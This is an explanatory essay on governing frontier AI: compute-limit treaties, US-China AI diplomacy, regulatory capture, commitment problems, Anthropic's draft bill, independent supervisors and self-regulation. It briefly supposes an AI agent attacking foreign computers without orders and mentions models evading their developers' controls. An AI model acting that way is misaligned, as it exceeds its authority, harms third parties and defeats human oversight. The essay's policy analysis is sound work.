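The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations could produce what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Verifying those limits would mean interviewing researchers and gathering intelligence on them, which is more intrusive than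 counting chips.

Coalition members would punish violations, first with diplomacy and economic sanctions and then, if necessary, with other measures to disrupt a project. Smaller states might join to gain security guarantees or access to AI infrastructure, or to avoid sanctions. The United States and China would join only if they feared superintelligence more than they wanted it. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

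They also admit that the treaty would give up America's lead, could expose secrets and might help authoritarian governments. Existing chips would remain in use, so a country that openly broke the agreement might be able to resume quickly. Destroying the chips would give other countries more time to respond, but it would also end many safe uses of AI.

The draft may already be losing its best chance to work. It controls the training of models but not their everyday use, and Scher and colleagues say that controlling training alone would be insufficient once a model could automate much of AI research. METR thinks Anthropic's July models might have passed the company's early-warning threshold, which suggests that this point may be near.

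### Diplomacy in December 2026

After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be useful even between rivals that don't trust each other. If an American AI agent attacked Chinese computers without orders, the United States could tell China that it hadn't ordered the attack before China took it for an act of war. But each country would have to report its own failures, and neither can fine the other for hiding them.

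Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

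On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

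None of these steps yet limits development or penalises a country that ignores its promises. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this is typical of governments that see AI as an arms race, which all endorse responsible AI but postpone real limits. Barrett's work gives another reason not to judge the Manchester Compact by its number of signatories. Nearly every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and complied perfectly, because it didn't require them to cut emissions.

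A vague agreement can lead to a strong one. Countries signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. The most useful early addition to a vague AI agreement would probably be a shared way to count chips and large training runs, since every stronger proposal depends on it.

### Whether slowing down would help China

The main objection to an American slowdown is that China would use it to catch up. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It points to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence in September 2025, backed by more than $53 billion.

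Amodei accepts part of this objection. He argues that democracies can pace AI development among themselves only as far as their lead over authoritarian rivals allows, which is why the third of his three steps is an agreement among governments. If the American lead is six months, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use for a one-sided pause, a complete halt would use it up in six months and development at half speed in a year.

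The American lead may be shorter than the 12 months of delay that Gan assumed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between the two countries' best work could be larger, though still well below 12 months.

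One reply to the objection is that a slowdown in America might also slow China to some extent, because companies that are behind can learn from the leader's products and published research. *Against racing to AGI* argues that fear of a rival gaining decisive power is as much a reason to cooperate as to race. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it.

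These replies do more to weaken the case for racing than to strengthen the case for stopping alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard with little fear of catastrophe will race whenever a cautious leader gives it the chance. The dispute therefore depends heavily on what Chinese leaders believe about the danger. Their public support for human control is weak evidence of this because they have so far given up nothing for it. A better test would be whether China accepted inspections in return for inspecting American labs.

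Governments also disagree about how to use a lead in AI. Amodei has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which could lengthen democracies' lead and let them slow down for longer. But the restrictions make it harder to offer China something in return for restraint. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that gets too far ahead can lose the chance of a bargain, so a government that waits for a safer lead before negotiating may wait too long.

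## Who designs the rules, and in whose interest

Mechanism design usually assumes that the designer wants the right outcome, knows enough to write rules that produce it, and will apply those rules as announced. Any of these assumptions can fail when the designer is a government that depends on AI companies for information and economic growth, or a group of companies writing rules for themselves.

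### The designer's motive

Leonid Hurwicz took the title of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), from the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that a wife whose husband has her guarded to keep her faithful will seduce the guards first. Game theorists usually assume that players make only the moves the rules allow. Real players can also break the rules, for example by bribing an inspector, so a mechanism needs enforcers, who have interests of their own.

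In the two-lab example, at risks of 20% and 40%, a lab gains 14 by secretly going fast, so it could offer an inspector up to 14 to stay silent. Suppose a second inspector discovers one bribe in five, and the first inspector then loses the job. The first inspector is better off refusing a bribe of 14 only if the job is worth at least 70 more than their next best option. But the second inspector might take a bribe too, and so might a third hired to check the second.

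The chain can end with someone who enforces the rules on principle or someone who gains by enforcing them. The rival lab has a reason to watch for cheating because it loses 34 when the other lab goes fast, but it might also profit from a false accusation.

The economist George Stigler was more pessimistic. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, a process now called regulatory capture. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to five companies and costs 300 million people $5 each. The public loses $500 million more than the companies gain. But each company gains $200 million and will lobby hard for the rule, while few people will write a letter to save $5. Stigler thought established companies especially valued rules that kept newcomers out. He pointed out that the American airline regulator had not allowed a single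 new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

Safety rules can favor large companies without anyone intending it. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. Regulatory capture isn't inevitable, however. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, even though most of the large carriers opposed it.

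### The designer's knowledge

In *Game-Theoretic Analyses of Trading Processes* (1987), the economist Robert Wilson complained that theorists treated too many things as common knowledge, including each actor's estimate of what the others want. Economists now call the principle that a mechanism should not depend on such details the "Wilson doctrine".

The second-price auction meets this demand because its rules refer only to the bids. In 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean described an auction that requires the seller to know much more. If bidders' values are even slightly correlated, a seller who knows the exact pattern can use side bets on rivals' bids to take nearly all of the bidders' expected gains. But a seller who is slightly wrong about the bidders' beliefs could drive them away.

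A regulator faces the same choice in the two-lab example at risks of 50% and 70%, where each lab does best by matching its rival. A lab that thinks there is a 25% chance its rival will be careful expects a payoff of 20 from care and 21.25 from speed, so a fine on speed of just over 1.25 would make it careful. If the lab puts that chance at 10%, the fine would have to exceed 3.5. Any fine above 5 makes care the dominant strategy, whatever the lab believes about its rival. A fine above 14 does so in all four of the example's games, so the regulator doesn't need to know which one the labs are playing.

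The regulator still has to know how much the prize is worth. If it were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the fine would have to exceed 140.

Limits on computing power fit the Wilson doctrine better than a risk ceiling does, because a regulator can apply them without estimating the probability of catastrophe. When a rule depends on facts that only developers know, officials have to ask developers how to write it, which gives industry a way to influence them.

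### The designer's commitment

A government may also announce a penalty and then waive it because enforcing it would hurt the country's leading firm. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this kind of broken promise in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

Suppose a government can detect every breach and announces a penalty *F* for going fast. The leading lab goes fast anyway. Enforcing the penalty now sets the lab back against foreign rivals, which costs the government *k* for each unit of the penalty. Waiving it costs the government *R* in lost credibility. The government enforces the penalty only if *kF* ≤ *R*, and the lab obeys only if it expects enforcement and *F* is at least 14. A penalty can meet both conditions only if

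$$R \ge 14k$$

If *R* is 10 and *k* is 0.5, any penalty between 14 and 20 works. If *k* is 1, the government will waive any penalty above 10, so the lab can ignore the threat. Announcing a larger penalty doesn't help, because the government would be even less willing to impose it.

European governments did something similar with the euro's budget rules, which allowed fines on members that ran large deficits. In November 2003, their finance ministers suspended enforcement against France and Germany, the two largest economies in the euro area.

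A legislature can make enforcement more credible by giving enforcement decisions to a body that isn't responsible for economic growth, much as many countries have given control of monetary policy to central banks. It can also let private parties sue. Neither fully solves the problem, because the legislature can later change the law.

### Too strict or too weak

In the autumn of 2026, critics attacked the leading AI developers' proposals from opposite directions. Some thought the developers wanted rules that would hurt their competitors. Karpf argued that every part of Amodei's September plan benefited Anthropic, which wanted the government to require other companies to adopt tests and audits it already used. Sacks has argued that safeguards for advanced AI could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework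 Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, agreed that AI needs guardrails but called the leading companies' plan a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compared outside evaluators to credit-rating agencies. The American securities regulator approved three agencies in 1975 without publishing criteria for how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Bond issuers paid for their own ratings, and the agencies gave top marks to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis. Gomez's motives need the same scrutiny as Amodei's, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises.

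On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates complained that it was too weak. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

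*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The draft would also override several state laws on frontier AI, leaving Congress as the only source of stronger rules.

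Bullock's objection complicates Gomez's comparison. The rating agencies, which did badly, had almost no new competitors, but self-certified evaluators might do badly even with many. In both cases the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor, so changing the number of assessors wouldn't remove the main conflict of interest.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question itself, without deferring to the department, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would write the commitment problem into law, because blocking the most widely used models would usually do the most economic harm.

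Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on security and the risks of automated AI research. He attributes the draft's weaknesses partly to Anthropic having been targeted by what he calls a capricious executive branch. A developer that supports safety rules may still distrust the officials who would apply them, and a court can protect it from a vindictive president. But a court could guard against such abuse while still weighing both sides' losses.

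### The developers' replies

Anthropic said the draft contained policies it had publicly supported since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Some ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new to put into legal language. Cimino also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

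Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that lawmakers naturally treat a company's draft as what the company is asking for. Even if everyone expects a compromise, an early draft can set the starting point for bargaining.

According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task by turning concepts into a complete document. He said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, and promised to lobby in person. In his September essay, he had written that the company supports well-considered regulation even when this leads to accusations of regulatory capture.

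### Evidence that could distinguish capture from sincerity

Stigler's theory can explain both complaints, because an established company might want strict rules for newcomers and weak rules for itself. But if critics count both strict and weak proposals as evidence of capture, no proposal could count against it. A proposal is evidence of capture only if it is more likely with capture than without it.

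Lawmakers could learn a lot about a sponsor's motives by offering amendments that keep a rule's protection but remove the sponsor's advantage. For example, they could have the regulator assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, or help small companies with compliance costs. A company that mainly wants safety should accept such changes more readily than one that mainly wants an advantage. Anthropic's draft allowed companies to pay evaluators directly, though Anthropic has said it prefers pooled or government funding. Whether it now supports a legal requirement for pooled funding would be some evidence of its motives.

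Private proposals are usually better evidence than public essays because they are less useful as publicity. In this respect the leaked draft counts against Anthropic, since it left out the limits on pace that Amodei was urging in public. If Cimino's explanation is right, later drafts should include those limits.

A company's own sacrifices also count, and larger ones count more. In November, Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities for the first 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

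Even a sincere developer may not want to go first, so the gap between 14 days and 60 doesn't prove insincerity. The six-week delay is probably better evidence of it, unless Anthropic had another reason for the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to think the measures would cost the company much.

Rules that require expensive paperwork from everyone favour large companies, while a limit that binds only the most capable models would hurt the leading company most, because its competitors could catch up. Amodei's support for speed limits is therefore harder to explain as regulatory capture than his support for audits.

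A captured designer can still propose a good rule. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer even though some chemical manufacturers stood to profit from it. The designer's motives matter most where outsiders can't judge a rule on its merits, as with technical definitions and exemptions.

### An outsider who can stop development

One response is to give someone outside the company the power to overrule it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes turning embedded evaluators into supervisors who could stop a lab from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. A pooled fund would pay the supervisors, and the lab could not dismiss them. A supervisor would first take a concern to a senior manager, then to the board, and finally to an independent body, with a time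 limit at each stage.

Labs could start without an agreement by publishing who can stop each kind of decision and how long they take to build and check each new model. A contract would then create the power to stop, taking effect only after a set number of labs had signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect legislation to be necessary eventually, because a lab facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract or move its work abroad. They cite the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks and expelled failing ones before the United States had a central bank.

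This arrangement needs supervisors with enough expertise to recognise danger, enough time to act and enough independence to use their power. Swiss regulators had wide powers over the bank Credit Suisse and worried about it for years, but they never used their strongest power before it collapsed in 2023.

Supervisors may hesitate to stop launches because most of their stops will look like mistakes. Suppose 5% of planned launches are dangerous, and a supervisor judges both dangerous and safe launches correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 launches, the supervisor stops 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. About two-thirds of the stops are needless, and a company could point to these mistakes, while the disasters prevented by the other stops would go unseen. The stops are still worthwhile overall if a dangerous launch does more than about twice as much harm as a needless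 delay.

To counter this pressure, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act and that others review them. They accept that this doesn't fully answer Hurwicz, because the reviewers need supervision too. Three of the authors also work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in the proposal.

### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government sets safety targets, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to meet them. AI developers must buy supervision from one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the targets, and the government revokes the licence of any that fails. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so critics of the company might ask whom the plan would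 benefit.

The proposal deals mainly with the designer's lack of knowledge, since officials would need to know what result they want but not how to achieve it. It needs measurable targets, several capable regulators, and a government able to detect a bad regulator. Developers must also face consequences if they switch to a more lenient regulator. Anthropic's draft resembled this system without the licences, which are the part that discourages regulators from competing by being lenient.

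Measuring results is hardest for catastrophes. Suppose a private regulator has ten clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 90%, compared with 99% if the regulator cuts each client's risk to 0.1%. Even at the higher risk, there is a 37% chance of ten years without one. A government would therefore have to judge regulators by other signs, such as near misses and test results, which developers can learn to manipulate.

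How a government pays auditors also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models a government that can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe companies can fail because companies behave safely when a good auditor is watching, so that auditor catches few and earns little. Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend paying auditors routinely and withholding the money if they miss something they should have found. This still requires someone to discover what the auditors missed.

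### Rules made by the participants

Ostrom studied communities that avoided the choice between an outside regulator and a market by writing and enforcing their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight design principles that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. A later review of 91 studies, by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás, found that the evidence broadly supported them. They could apply to frontier AI as follows:

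| Ostrom's principle | Possible version for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A published test for which developers and models the rules cover |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Stricter duties for more dangerous models |
| Those affected can help change the rules | Votes for small developers and the public as well as leading labs |
| Monitors who answer to the participants | Evaluators that the whole group appoints |
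| Penalties that start small and rise | Warnings, then public findings, then limits on development |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A standing arbitrator for disputed redactions or breaches |
| Government recognition of the right to organise | Legal permission for joint safety rules |
| Several levels of organisation | Company, national and international rules that support each other |

Rules that participants design themselves can give them reasons to monitor one another. Where farmers take turns drawing irrigation water, the next farmer will notice if the current one takes too long. Participants also know local facts that an official might miss, and they have less reason to resist rules they wrote themselves.

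The comparison with AI is weakest on who bears the harm. Farmers who ruin their own water supply lose their crops, but most of the people an AI disaster would hurt don't run AI companies. If only developers write the rules, they may give too little weight to the public's losses. Small penalties that rise gradually also work badly if the first serious breach could do irreversible harm.

Industries that regulate themselves have a mixed record. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American reactor operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes much of the institute's success to the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. By contrast, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members of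 the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme improved no faster than other chemical companies. That programme had no real penalties for members that ignored it.

Government enforcement also backed up the nuclear operators' self-regulation. The operators' institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute's pressure then helped to force out the company's leaders.
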